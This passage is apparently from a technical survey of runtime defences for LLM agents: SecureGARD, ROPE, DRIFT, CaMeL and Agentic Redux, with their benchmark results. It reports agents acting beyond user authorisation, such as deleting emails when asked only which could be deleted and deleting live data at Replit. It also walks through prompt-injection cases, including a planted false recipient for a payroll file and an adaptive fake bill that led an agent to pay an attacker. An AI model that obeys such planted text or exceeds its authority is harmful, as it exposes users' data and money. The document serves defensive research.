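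*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed a user's instructions when no technical control stops them. In one example, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some. Agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. On matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures of the work (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Defences against prompt injection would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

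Ordinary code can check whether an action stays within a budget or uses a permitted file, but *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that such code can only estimate whether the user wanted the action. Asking the user may help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The agents chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which agents asked and on which tasks.

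Software can detect some misuse by keeping a running total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed the user's consent. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose reduced this only to 20, while a guard that added up the disclosures reduced it to zero without blocking any legitimate runs. Agentic Redux addresses the similar problem of several agents together overspending a shared budget.

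Other misuse leaves no sign in a single run. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when Alex is free, but not why he is busy. Alex is free at both ten and eleven, but the assistant offers ten when his other appointment is an ordinary meeting and eleven when it is a confidential job interview. A colleague who knows this pattern can infer the interview from an offer of eleven. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, because each run is acceptable by itself.

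Nine models also judged such runs. Eight approved every step when they saw the runs separately, and the ninth objected in three of 30 trials. When they could compare two runs, eight of the nine recognised the problem every time. A company rarely has two otherwise identical runs to compare, so it may do better to keep the reason from the agent. A calendar tool that returned only free and busy times would do this, as would a proxy like Redpanda's that removed appointment titles before the agent read them.

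## SecureGARD: an ontology that checks each tool call

A company that uses Progent or ChainCaps has to write new rules or descriptions whenever it adds a tool. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that attaches rules to a kind of action, such as sending an email, and applies them to every tool that performs it. The rules form an ontology, and software checks each tool call against them before the call runs. The paper also measures how often attacks succeed.

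### From a tool call to a verdict

Palantir's ontology describes a company's own objects, such as flights and aircraft. SecureGARD's ontology describes actions and *states*, the conditions that actions depend on or change. One state is `VerifiedRecipient`, which means that reliable evidence links an address to the intended person. Four relations connect actions to states:

- an action *requires* a state that must hold before it runs;
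- it *establishes* a state that becomes true when it succeeds;
- it *invalidates* a state that stops being true when it succeeds;
- it *observes* a state that its result can confirm.

These rules are the same for every task. A separate store holds verified facts about the current task, such as whether a lookup has confirmed someone's address.

When the agent proposes a call, the software takes these steps:

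1. It maps the call to an action class. Two email tools with different names and parameters both become `SendEmailAction`. The software also notes where the tool and each parameter value came from.
2. It checks the *execution boundary*, a set of limits that come from the user's request, the tool's capabilities and the origin of the parameters. One fixed rule forbids any change that serves neither the user's original goal nor an approved revision of the plan. A call that crosses the boundary is *forbidden*.
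3. It compares the states that the action requires, Req, with the verified facts, F. The missing states are M = Req ∖ F. If M is empty, the call is *ready* and runs. Otherwise it is *waiting*.
4. After a successful call, it updates the facts to F′ = (F ∖ Inv) ∪ Est ∪ Obs. This removes the states that the action invalidates and adds those that it establishes or that its structured result confirms.

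The waiting verdict lets SecureGARD hold a call that may be legitimate while the agent looks for the missing evidence. The software records the held call and what evidence is missing, and it applies the same checks to every step the agent takes to find that evidence.

The later steps work only if the first one is right. If the software classed a payment tool as read-only, the payment rules would not apply to it.

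The four relations are also less expressive than Palantir's submission criteria. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the relations do not yet capture timing, dependencies between actions or more complex conditions. The shop's rule that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval depends on an amount, so the ontology probably could not express it without a separate action class for large refunds.

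### The payroll file

In Xiong and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. An attacker has planted an email with a false address for Dora and a claim that someone has already verified it. An agent without a defence might send the file to that address.

SecureGARD turns the agent's call into a `SendEmailAction`, which requires `VerifiedRecipient` for Dora and this address. The email's claim does not count as a fact because free text cannot add anything to the store, so the call waits.

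The ontology also lists a contact lookup as an action that can observe the missing state. The agent proposes the lookup, which passes the same checks and returns Dora's real address. The two addresses conflict, so the software changes its verdict on the original call to forbidden. To send the file to the real address, the agent would have to make a new call.

SecureGARD blocks the file from being sent until the fact about the recipient is in the store. A prompt could tell the model to look up every recipient but couldn't enforce it.

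The protection depends on who can change the underlying record, as with the operating-status condition in Palantir's airline example. If the agent can edit contacts, a planted message could first lead it to change Dora's address. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded agent runs through formal checks, similarly found that the value of the checks depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rule language could express.

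### What ASB and AgentDyn test

Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. One of these, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, covers ten scenarios, such as finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. In its prompt-injection tests, an attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool that the attacker has added to its list (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). A control that allows only trusted tools can stop such attacks easily, as Progent's results showed.

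AgentDyn is harder for defences because the agent cannot plan the whole task in advance. For example, a payment above $500 may trigger an email with a one-time password, which the agent has to find and enter. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote its 60 tasks about shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life, and combined them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. They found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. AgentDyn tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo and one in ASB, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in first.

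### SecureGARD, Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL compared

The comparison also includes *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Before the agent reads any outside text, a model generates the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from this plan, DRIFT allows calls that only read data and uses a model to check whether other calls fit the user's request. A third component removes from each tool result any instructions that conflict with that request.

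Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, then the attack success rate. GPT-4o-mini is an old model from 2024, and Qwen3.8-Flash is much newer.

| System | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | ASB, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.4 / 27.3 | 51.7 / 49.1 | 46.7 / 50.0 | 87.3 / 2.8 | 23.7 / 10.5 | 73.3 / 2.2 |
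| Tool filter | 59.5 / 9.0 | not tested | 6.7 / 6.2 | 53.1 / 0.8 | not tested | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Progent | 45.3 / 10.3 | 25.5 / 15.8 | 6.7 / 10.3 | 67.3 / 2.5 | 20.0 / 0.5 | 15.0 / 0.2 |
| DRIFT | 57.3 / 2.3 | 26.5 / 4.7 | 18.3 / 3.1 | 65.7 / 0.4 | 29.3 / 2.3 | 11.7 / 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 30.3 / 0.7 | not tested | 0.0 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 0.0 | not tested | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SecureGARD | 58.8 / 0.0 | 34.8 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 61.4 / 0.0 | 35.3 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |

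No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on any benchmark with either model. It completed more tasks than DRIFT in five of the six columns. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 61.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 37.3% for the undefended agent, which the attacks often diverted from its work.

SecureGARD reduces task completion most on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 44 of the 60 tasks without a defence and 16 with SecureGARD. Only 2.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence, so a company would lose almost two-thirds of the completed work to prevent a small number of attacks. That might be worthwhile for an agent that moves large sums, but hardly for one that files documents.

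With Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD completed more ASB tasks than the undefended agent. But this newer model's undefended score was less than half of GPT-4o-mini's, so the test format probably did not suit it, and the gain may have little to do with the ontology.

The other systems fail tasks for different reasons. CaMeL writes its program before it reads any outside text, so it cannot include steps that become necessary only later. It completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model Li and colleagues tried. Its AgentDojo score here is far below the score in the revised CaMeL paper but close to the SecureClaw team's result. Progent has difficulty assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and its errors accumulate over a long task until it has blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT adapts better but still depends on its first plan.

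These scores may understate how useful the defences would be if a person were available to approve actions. AgentDyn's standard instructions tell agents to finish tasks without asking for confirmation, and DRIFT's own tests counted a request for the user's approval as a refusal.

AgentDojo is also a weaker test of SecureGARD than the other two benchmarks. Some of the ontology's rules were learned from 40% of AgentDojo's user tasks, and the results seem to cover all 97 tasks, including the ones used for learning.

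### How much the ontology contributes

SecureGARD also edits tool results before the model reads them, which may account for much of its security. Xiong and colleagues traced all 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini.

| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| The software altered at least one tool result | 421 |
| The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal | 38 |
| The software rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
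| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attacker's goal was complete | 0 |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 27.3% of 477 runs, or about 130. With SecureGARD, the agent proposed an action matching the attack in only 38. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent proposing fewer harmful calls for the ontology to check, most likely because SecureGARD edits tool results.

The ontology rejected or deferred a matching action in 13 runs. Matching actions ran in 26, and some runs are in both groups because an agent could try again after a refusal. None of the 26 achieved the attacker's full goal. An attack can need several actions, or one action with exactly the right arguments, so an action can match the goal without achieving it. The benchmark checks only for the full goal, so matching actions in those 26 runs could still have done damage.

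One attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. The recommendation involves no tool call, so the ontology could not block it. If the 477 runs included this attack, either the editing or the model's judgement must have stopped it.

The researchers removed one part of the system at a time, and these ablations also suggest that the ontology plays a modest role in security. One attack succeeded in 477 runs without the check on required states, and eight succeeded without the rule that ties changes to the user's goal. Every ablation kept the editing of tool results, so they cannot show how many attacks the ontology would stop on its own.

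DRIFT's tests did include that comparison. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues found that cleaning tool results, with no other defence, reduced attack success from 30.7% to 9.0%. Task completion without an attack fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 61.5%. SecureGARD cleans results differently, so the figures may not apply to it, but they show that this step can greatly reduce successful attacks without an ontology.

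The ontology had a larger effect on how much work the agent finished. Without the shared action classes, completion fell by 34.1 percentage points in runs with no attack and by 29.3 points under attack. Without the chance to recover from a waiting verdict, it fell by 8.3 and 9.8 points, respectively. An agent that learns which fact is missing can find it, whereas a bare refusal may end the task.

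### Learning rules from past runs

The ontology starts with rules that people wrote, and SecureGARD adds rules learned from recorded runs before deployment. It learns from these runs what actions depend on and what they change. AgentGuardian also learns from records, but it treats past behaviour as a guide to what an agent may do.

Suppose in two separate training tasks an email had to wait because nobody had verified the recipient, and in two others the same kind of email went through once the recipient was verified. A language model could then propose the rule that `SendEmailAction` requires `VerifiedRecipient`. The model receives summaries of verified events without the raw text of the runs, which makes it harder for a planted instruction to influence the rules. Several attempts at the same task count as one piece of evidence.

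Ordinary software then decides whether to accept the proposal. The new rule must:

- correct a failure in the training runs;
- be logically consistent with the existing rules;
- preserve a set of protected conclusions;
- agree with evidence from tasks kept aside for validation.

If several changes qualify, the software chooses the smallest.

This process added 24 rules from AgentDojo. On ASB, which wasn't used to learn the rules, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini then fell from 4.3% to zero, while task completion without an attack fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. So the learned rules helped with unfamiliar tools. But the attack success rate was 49.1% for the undefended agent, so the original version of SecureGARD had already prevented most of the attacks.

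Xiong and colleagues freeze the general rules before the agent starts work. The agent can then add verified facts about its task, but nothing it reads or does can change a rule. An attacker who controls an email can therefore affect at most the current task. Freezing also keeps the agent under the same rules that passed the tests. An agent that can edit a live schema, as some Palantir agents can, might change a rule and then act under it.

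Learning also cannot expand the agent's authority, because the execution boundary is separate from the rules that learning can change. A proposed rule can use only the four relations and the existing names for actions and states. It cannot allow an agent to pay a new supplier or remove the requirement that a change serve the user's goal.

A bad rule could still weaken protection inside the boundary. If the software accepted a rule that reading an email establishes `VerifiedRecipient`, the payroll call would change from waiting to ready. The evidence requirements make such a mistake unlikely, but someone should review any new rule about what establishes a state as carefully as they would review a new permission.

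Frozen rules can become outdated. If a supplier changes how its payment system works, they may block legitimate payments until someone repeats the training. *VEPA* (2026) instead revises its rules while the agent is in use. A language model proposes each change, and software verifies it and replays earlier cases to check whether it would undo correct decisions. The paper also cites older research on deriving access rules from logs, where overly permissive rules were a central concern when evidence was sparse. A company with few records of a rare but dangerous action, such as closing an account, would have the same problem with either system.

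### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All the attacks on SecureGARD came from the benchmarks, and none was written to defeat it. Xiong and colleagues ran the same 477 AgentDojo attacks with four random seeds, and none succeeded in 1,908 runs. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the repeated runs added no new attacks. The benchmark attacks are also weak against newer models. AgentDyn's default attack wraps the malicious instruction in a standard message that marks it as important, and Li and colleagues think many newer models learned during training to resist that wording.

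*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapts. A language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds based on how many times it succeeded, but isn't told which defence is in place. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this raised attack success from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. DRIFT's designers had found an increase of only 0.7 points with their own adapted attacks, so tests by a defence's own designers may not be enough.

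One of the successful attacks involved a bill. The original version contained an obvious message to the AI assistant, which PIGuard removed. The revised version looked like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. Nothing in it looked like an instruction to an agent, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

An attack of this kind would test SecureGARD's two layers separately. The layer that edits tool results might miss the notice, as PIGuard did. The ontology could still stop the payment if it required a verified payee and the agent could consult a reliable record. The rule about the user's goal might not help, because the user did ask the agent to pay this bill. Until someone runs such a test, SecureGARD's score of zero cannot be compared with results from defences that have faced adaptive attackers.

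CaMeL held up well against AutoDojo, though it completed far fewer tasks. So did ROPE, which an overlapping team designed and which uses no ontology.

### Checking where values came from, without an ontology

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a table of the parameters that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and decides which sources may supply each value. These can include the user's own words, an email from a sender the user named, or a protected field in the user's records. Ordinary code then blocks any call whose value does not appear in an accepted source. As in SecureGARD, text that claims to come from Dora is not evidence that it did, so the email system has to confirm the sender.

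ROPE also guards against an agent changing Dora's address and then relying on the new one. A value can enter a trusted record only if it has passed a check at least as strict as the one for its later use. Ma and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the records trustworthy throughout a task.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks with an attack success rate of 0.3%, while SecureGARD completed 20.0% with a rate of zero. The scores come from separate papers, but both report 46.7% for the undefended agent and 18.3% for DRIFT, so the setups were probably similar. Much of ROPE's advantage may come from using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose its sources. With weaker models choosing them, ROPE completed only 20.0–23.3% of tasks.

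ROPE also resisted attacks spread over many steps, the kind that ToolFence handled worst. None succeeded against ROPE with any of the three models tested, while Progent let through 8.7% of them with GPT-4o-mini and 15.1% with an older Qwen model.

The attacks that got past ROPE show what a check on tool calls can miss. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 of the standard attacks succeeded. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply. In 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to text that an attacker could edit. SecureGARD's `VerifiedRecipient` rule would also allow the phishing link, because the recipient is genuine.

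Like CaMeL, ROPE can block a genuine payment. It blocked payment of an electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. SecureGARD's waiting verdict could help by sending the agent to look for the supplier's account elsewhere, but only if a trustworthy record exists. An enterprise ontology could provide that record if the company keeps its approved suppliers as objects and does not let the agent edit their account numbers.

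## Agentic Redux: proving that limits hold and decisions are recorded

SecureGARD and ROPE check one agent's calls during one task. When several agents share a budget or a set of records, each can stay within its own limits while their actions together break a rule. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) addresses this with an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which agents can only propose changes and a single adjudicator decides whether to make them. The adjudicator is ordinary code with no language model, though Sterling calls it the "meta-agent". Sterling proves that agents can never bring the system into a state that breaks a declared rule, and that a log records every decision.

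### Two purchases and one budget

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and Agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each has only its own records. Either purchase fits the budget, so each passes a separate check, but together they cost $105,000.

Database researchers call this *write skew*. Two programs each make a change that is valid on the data they read, but together the changes break a rule. The changes can be to different records, so software that looks only for conflicting writes doesn't detect the problem. Write skew differs from agents overwriting the same record, which *S-Bus* (2026) reports in all 20 trials where four agents wrote to one shared entry without coordination.

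In Agentic Redux, both agents send their proposals to the adjudicator, which handles one at a time. If A's proposal arrives first, spending rises to $45,000 and the adjudicator refuses B's. It refuses A's instead if B's arrives first. The adjudicator doesn't compare the merits of the two purchases, so an agent following a planted instruction could use up the budget before a more useful request arrives.

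### How the adjudicator handles a proposal

The design borrows from Redux, a tool that keeps all of a web application's data in one place and sends every change through it. Each agent receives a *slice* of the state, meaning only the fields its job requires. It can consult a language model or other tools before proposing an action. The rules are *invariants*, statements that must be true of the state after every change, such as "total spending is at most $100,000".

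For each proposal, the adjudicator takes these steps:

1. It calculates the state that the action would produce, without saving it.
2. It checks this candidate state against the invariants in a fixed order.
3. If every invariant holds, it saves the new state and logs the approval.
4. If one fails, it stops checking, leaves the state unchanged, and logs the refusal with the name of that invariant. The designer can also have a failed invariant send the proposal to a person.

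An invariant applies to the resulting state, whichever action produced it, whereas Palantir's submission criteria each belong to one action type. Invariants also catch some bugs in the code that calculates the new state. Checking an invariant is like running one of Clark and Wilson's integrity verification procedures before each change takes effect.

It also avoids the prediction problem that Harrison and colleagues proved unsolvable in general. The adjudicator doesn't need to work out where a series of permitted changes might lead, because it checks each new state before saving it.

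### A drug test billed on old information

Sterling developed Agentic Redux while designing healthcare billing software in Arizona, where the state's AHCCCS programme limits how many urine drug tests it will pay for. A *presumptive* test gives a general result, such as "opioids detected". A *definitive* test costs more and identifies the specific drug, and the rules require a definitive test to confirm a presumptive result. A patient can have up to three definitive tests in 90 days if their last positive test was at least 90 days ago, or at most one every seven days if they tested positive in the last 30 days.

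In Sterling's example, a patient called David starts in the 90-day tier and has a negative definitive test on March 23. On March 26, a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test the same day. The positive result moves him to the lowest tier, and he had a definitive test three days earlier, so the programme won't pay for the new one. A billing agent that still has his old tier would count it as the second of three and expect payment.

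The adjudicator has the test orders, the claims and the current tier, so it can refuse the claim even if the billing agent's information is out of date. But if the claim arrives before the positive result, the adjudicator's own records still show the old tier, and it approves the claim.

Recording the late result would also produce a state in which a patient in the lowest tier has two covered tests within a week. If the invariant compares all recent tests with the current tier, the adjudicator would reject a true medical result. The designer would have to write the invariant to check each test against the tier that applied on its date, or send such conflicts to a person.

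A simpler defence against old information is to refuse any action if the data has changed since the agent read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares this with checking the conditions that make an action safe. In its tests of 16 database operations, such as restarting a job or revoking someone's role, another program changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit number, were harmless.

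| What the software checks before the write | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Actions completed safely, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the declared safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write in these tests. Checking conditions, which is closest to Sterling's approach, obstructed far less legitimate work.

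The check on the record also had to use a version number that the software had stored. When the check used the number in the model's request instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received.

### From an ontology to roles and invariants

Sterling starts with an ontology in the older, purely descriptive sense. A human expert writes it using the general categories of Basic Formal Ontology, which distinguish things that persist, such as a patient, from processes, such as ordering a test, and from roles, such as being an employee. A language model then turns the description into agent roles and rules that the adjudicator can run.

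The model derives the roles by first listing the fields that each process reads or writes. It groups processes whose lists overlap substantially and creates one role for each group. It then checks that no role has access to a field its processes don't need. In the billing case, this produced separate roles for lab orders, billing and clinical analysis. The method applies least privilege to what agents can read as well as what they can change.

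The invariants come from policy rules in the ontology and from the conditions that must hold before each process. In Sterling's second application, the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, one policy rule limits how many reports a maintainer can receive in a given period. A precondition prevents publication until a fix is out, unless the vulnerability is already public or the agreed deadline has passed. An expert can look for missing rules by following a patient or vulnerability through its life cycle and asking at each stage which forbidden changes the invariants would still allow.

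Sterling cites research in which language models were worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over existing ones. The method therefore uses the expert's time mainly to write and correct the ontology. Sterling has used it in seven domains but does not report how many rules the models missed or compare the results with rules that experts wrote directly.

Sterling's advice lets an agent enforce a rule that concerns only its own slice, leaving the adjudicator to handle rules that span several agents. This seems risky because an agent misled by a planted instruction might ignore its own rule. In the formal version, the adjudicator checks every invariant on its list, so a company should put all the important rules on that list.

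### The two theorems

The first theorem, *invariant preservation*, establishes that if the initial state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach. The proof goes step by step:

1. The initial state *s*₀ satisfies the invariants by assumption.
2. Suppose a later state *s*<sub>*j*</sub> also satisfies them. The next step either leaves the records unchanged or saves a state that the adjudicator has just checked.
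3. In both cases *s*<sub>*j*+1</sub> satisfies the invariants, and the same argument covers every state after it.

The proof does not depend on the agents' reasoning, so it holds even if they hallucinate, follow planted instructions or act maliciously. Sterling treats model replies, tool results and the order of proposals as one arbitrary sequence, then proves the theorem for every possible sequence. Write skew therefore cannot break a declared invariant.

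Under the second theorem, *audit log integrity*, each adjudication adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and no step changes or removes an earlier entry. An approval entry contains the action and the time. A refusal entry also contains the first invariant that failed and an explanation, so an auditor can find forbidden attempts that Palantir's action log would omit.

The paper's introduction describes a log that also stores each new state and a proof that the invariants hold, but the formal log entry contains neither. The code that applies an action always produces the same result from the same inputs, so an auditor with the initial state and the exact version of that code could reconstruct the states by replaying the approved actions in order. The log also omits the model's prompts and replies, so it does not show why an agent made a proposal. The adjudicator stops at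 the first failure, so the log records only one broken rule even when a proposal breaks several.

A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions. The central argument is short enough for a reader to check. Sterling also released working code for both applications, but reports no benchmark of how often agents finish their work or how the system performs under attack. Neither theorem guarantees that agents get useful work done, because an adjudicator that refused every proposal would satisfy both.

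### What the proofs assume

Sterling's proofs apply to a small formal language, so a bug in the real adjudicator could still let a bad change through. Sterling acknowledges this and recommends a separate layer of software that monitors each agent for behaviour the design should prevent.

The real system also needs complete mediation, meaning that every effect must go through the adjudicator. Agents could bypass it through direct access to the database or, less obviously, through tools they can use before proposing anything. If a tool sends emails or makes payments, the effect happens before the adjudicator has anything to check. A company therefore has to keep such tools away from the agents and let other software perform the effect after approval.

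Software must check the data and save the change in one operation. Zheng and colleagues also tested software that did the check first and the save separately. When another program altered the data between the two steps, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check.

Facts from outside the system are harder to secure. In the vulnerability application, a patch-tracking agent reads public announcements and proposes updates to the record of whether a fix is available. A fake announcement could lead it to record a fix that doesn't exist. The disclosure agent could then propose publishing the details, and both changes might satisfy every invariant. Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside signals accurately.

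Similarly, no step in the formal language can delete a log entry, but an administrator might be able to delete the file that holds it. The theorems also don't guarantee that the log stays confidential or that an agent can't leak data through an approved change. For example, DelegateGuard's code reviewer could leak data in a public comment.

### Badly chosen invariants

The adjudicator enforces its rules even when they are wrong. If the clinic's invariant allowed three definitive tests in 90 days but left out the stricter limit after a positive result, the adjudicator would approve David's second test, and the log would show an ordinary approval. Both theorems would still hold, as they would for a system with no invariants.

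Sterling suggests writing an invariant that matters only at certain stages so that it passes automatically at all others. If the designer names the wrong stage, the invariant never blocks the change it was meant to prevent. This mistake is hard to find by reading the rules because the invariant is still on the list.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the declared conditions incomplete. They added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five. In a simulation, they also removed one type of condition at a time. The complete check had allowed no unsafe decisions. For models that always proposed an action, 8.3% of decisions were unsafe without the policy conditions and 6.8% without the operational conditions.

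Even a sensible invariant can block the wrong agent. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same group of servers. One was repairing services that ran a faulty software version. Just before it repaired one of them, the other agent read that service's version and created a matching test copy. Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty version.

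An invariant requiring the copy to match the live service would not prevent this, because the two matched when the second agent created the copy. The repair would break the match, so the adjudicator would refuse the repair and leave both services faulty. The designer would need an action that updated both together, or an invariant that banned the faulty version from new copies.

### When a person overrides the adjudicator

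Arizona's rules require a person to decide how to respond when a patient relapses. Sterling therefore adds a queue for proposals that need human judgement. The person, whom Sterling calls a counselor, can reject the proposal or save a new state. That state must have the right format, but it can differ from the one the agent proposed and can violate any invariant.

The first theorem then holds only if every human decision also preserves the invariants. The log remains complete. It records who made the decision, which proposal prompted it, the state they saved and the result of each invariant check, so an auditor can search for every override that violated an invariant.

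An override can also disrupt later work. Suppose a manager allows spending to reach $105,000. The adjudicator checks the entire state after each proposal, so it would find the budget exceeded even if an agent proposed only to correct a supplier's address. It could not approve any agent's proposal until one brought spending back within the limit. Sterling leaves this kind of recovery to the surrounding software.

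### One adjudicator for many agents

The checks should rarely cause a delay. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checking the conditions and writing the change took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. Checking invariants that span many records would take longer, but probably still much less time than a language model takes to write a proposal.

Sterling's formal model also runs the agents one at a time, including any calls to a language model. A company that did the same would lose much of the benefit of having several agents, but it could let them work in parallel and queue only their proposals. The invariants would still hold, because the adjudicator would check each proposal against the current state. However, agents would waste more work on proposals that had become invalid by the time they were checked, and some decisions based on old information would pass the check because they broke no invariant.

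*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. One agent read a ticket, another agent changed it, and the first agent then passed on the outdated version. The software missed the mistake because it checked only agents that wrote data. The mistake occurred in 3% of such sessions. Agents in Agentic Redux cannot message each other, so passing on the ticket would require a proposal. The adjudicator would still approve the proposal unless an invariant covered the outdated information.

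Lyu and colleagues measured how coordination affects speed and token use on ten sets of tasks in which agents shared data. Locking the data while an agent worked made the group only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Restarting an agent whenever its data changed was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Their own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent of a relevant change and lets it repair its plan. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, and its correctness was within 5% of that baseline. But it relies on the model to determine whether a change matters, and a cheap model got this wrong in 5% of trials. For a spending limit, such notices could reduce wasted work, but the final check should stay in ordinary code.

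Human decisions would cause much longer delays. In Sterling's formal version, all agents stop while a proposal waits for a person, so that the person decides on current information. The drug-test rules concern one patient at a time, so a clinic could run a separate adjudicator for each patient and pause only that patient's work. For vulnerability disclosure, a separate adjudicator for each vulnerability would not be enough, because the limit on reports to a maintainer applies across many vulnerabilities. A shared adjudicator could enforce that limit, but one difficult case would delay all the others. Sterling mentions designs with several adjudicators or parallel proposals but leaves them for later work.

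### Testing operating limits before deployment

An ontology can also supply tests that might reveal a bad rule before an agent starts work. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) uses an ontology to derive an *operational envelope*, which specifies the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and level of independence. For example, a compliance agent may report a suspicious transaction but not approve a loan. A model then uses the ontology to write test scenarios. The paper proposes that an agent that passes at least 95% of these tests can go into service, one that passes 80–95% needs human approval, and software blocks any agent that scores lower.

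Tuan and Sanyal describe a bank's screening agent that missed two names on a sanctions list because a rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Simulated tests exposed the faulty rule, but a proof that the agent always followed the rule would not have.

Their main experiment is less encouraging. Tests based on the ontology covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, so an agent could pass them all with more than half of the requirements untested. Tests built around invented types of user covered 33.1%, a plain prompt 41%, and a prompt with extracts from the ontology 45%. The results for the two prompts did not differ significantly from those for the full ontology. The ontology also did not significantly improve the detection of deliberately introduced faults.

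No agent in the study reached the 95% threshold, and the software that would block deployment is still a proposal. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and one author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements used to judge it.

### Making decisions on a copy of the graph

*From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes LOM-action, a system from the business-software company Yonyou that uses an ontology to prepare the data before an agent makes a decision. When an expense claim arrives, the system copies the graph of people who can approve expenses, removes those who are ineligible under the current rules, and finds a route through the rest. The original graph stays unchanged, and a log of each operation lets an auditor replay the decision.

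In 1,100 tests on small artificial graphs, LOM-action gave the right answer 93.8% of the time, compared with about 80% for two general-purpose models. When the task was to remove ineligible items and then check whether two points were connected, LOM-action got every answer right. The other models scored 66% and 64%, and their errors often came from searching the original graph instead of the filtered one.

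LOM-action also scored 98.7% for making the expected sequence of tool calls, compared with 24.4% and 36.2%. This measure favours it because Zhu and colleagues had trained their model, but not the others, on 2,200 examples of such sequences. On simple questions, the other models often answered correctly without using a tool, which leaves no record of operations to audit. Zhu and colleagues did not test a model with the same training but without the simulation step, so it is unclear how much the ontology contributed.

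The model itself calls the tools that remove ineligible approvers. If it skips a call or enters the wrong name, it can route the claim to someone who should not approve it. The log would contain the evidence, but an auditor might find it only after the company had paid.

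## Security failures in deployed enterprise systems

Sterling's proofs assume that every change goes through the adjudicator and that its rules are correct. In deployed systems, organisations often get one of these wrong, or let someone use permissions meant for someone else. A *policy failure* occurs when the software checks a request but its rules allow something they should refuse. In a *coverage failure*, a harmful action takes a path that the software doesn't check. In an *identity failure*, the rules are correct but the software applies them to the wrong caller.

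The five cases below differ in how much went wrong. At Replit an agent deleted live data, and in Australia an agent broke into government systems. Security researchers found the flaws in Salesforce's and ServiceNow's products and reported them to the companies. The US Army case comes from an internal review of a prototype. The review's findings concern human users, but an agent working through a soldier's account would have had the same access.

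### The Army's battlefield platform

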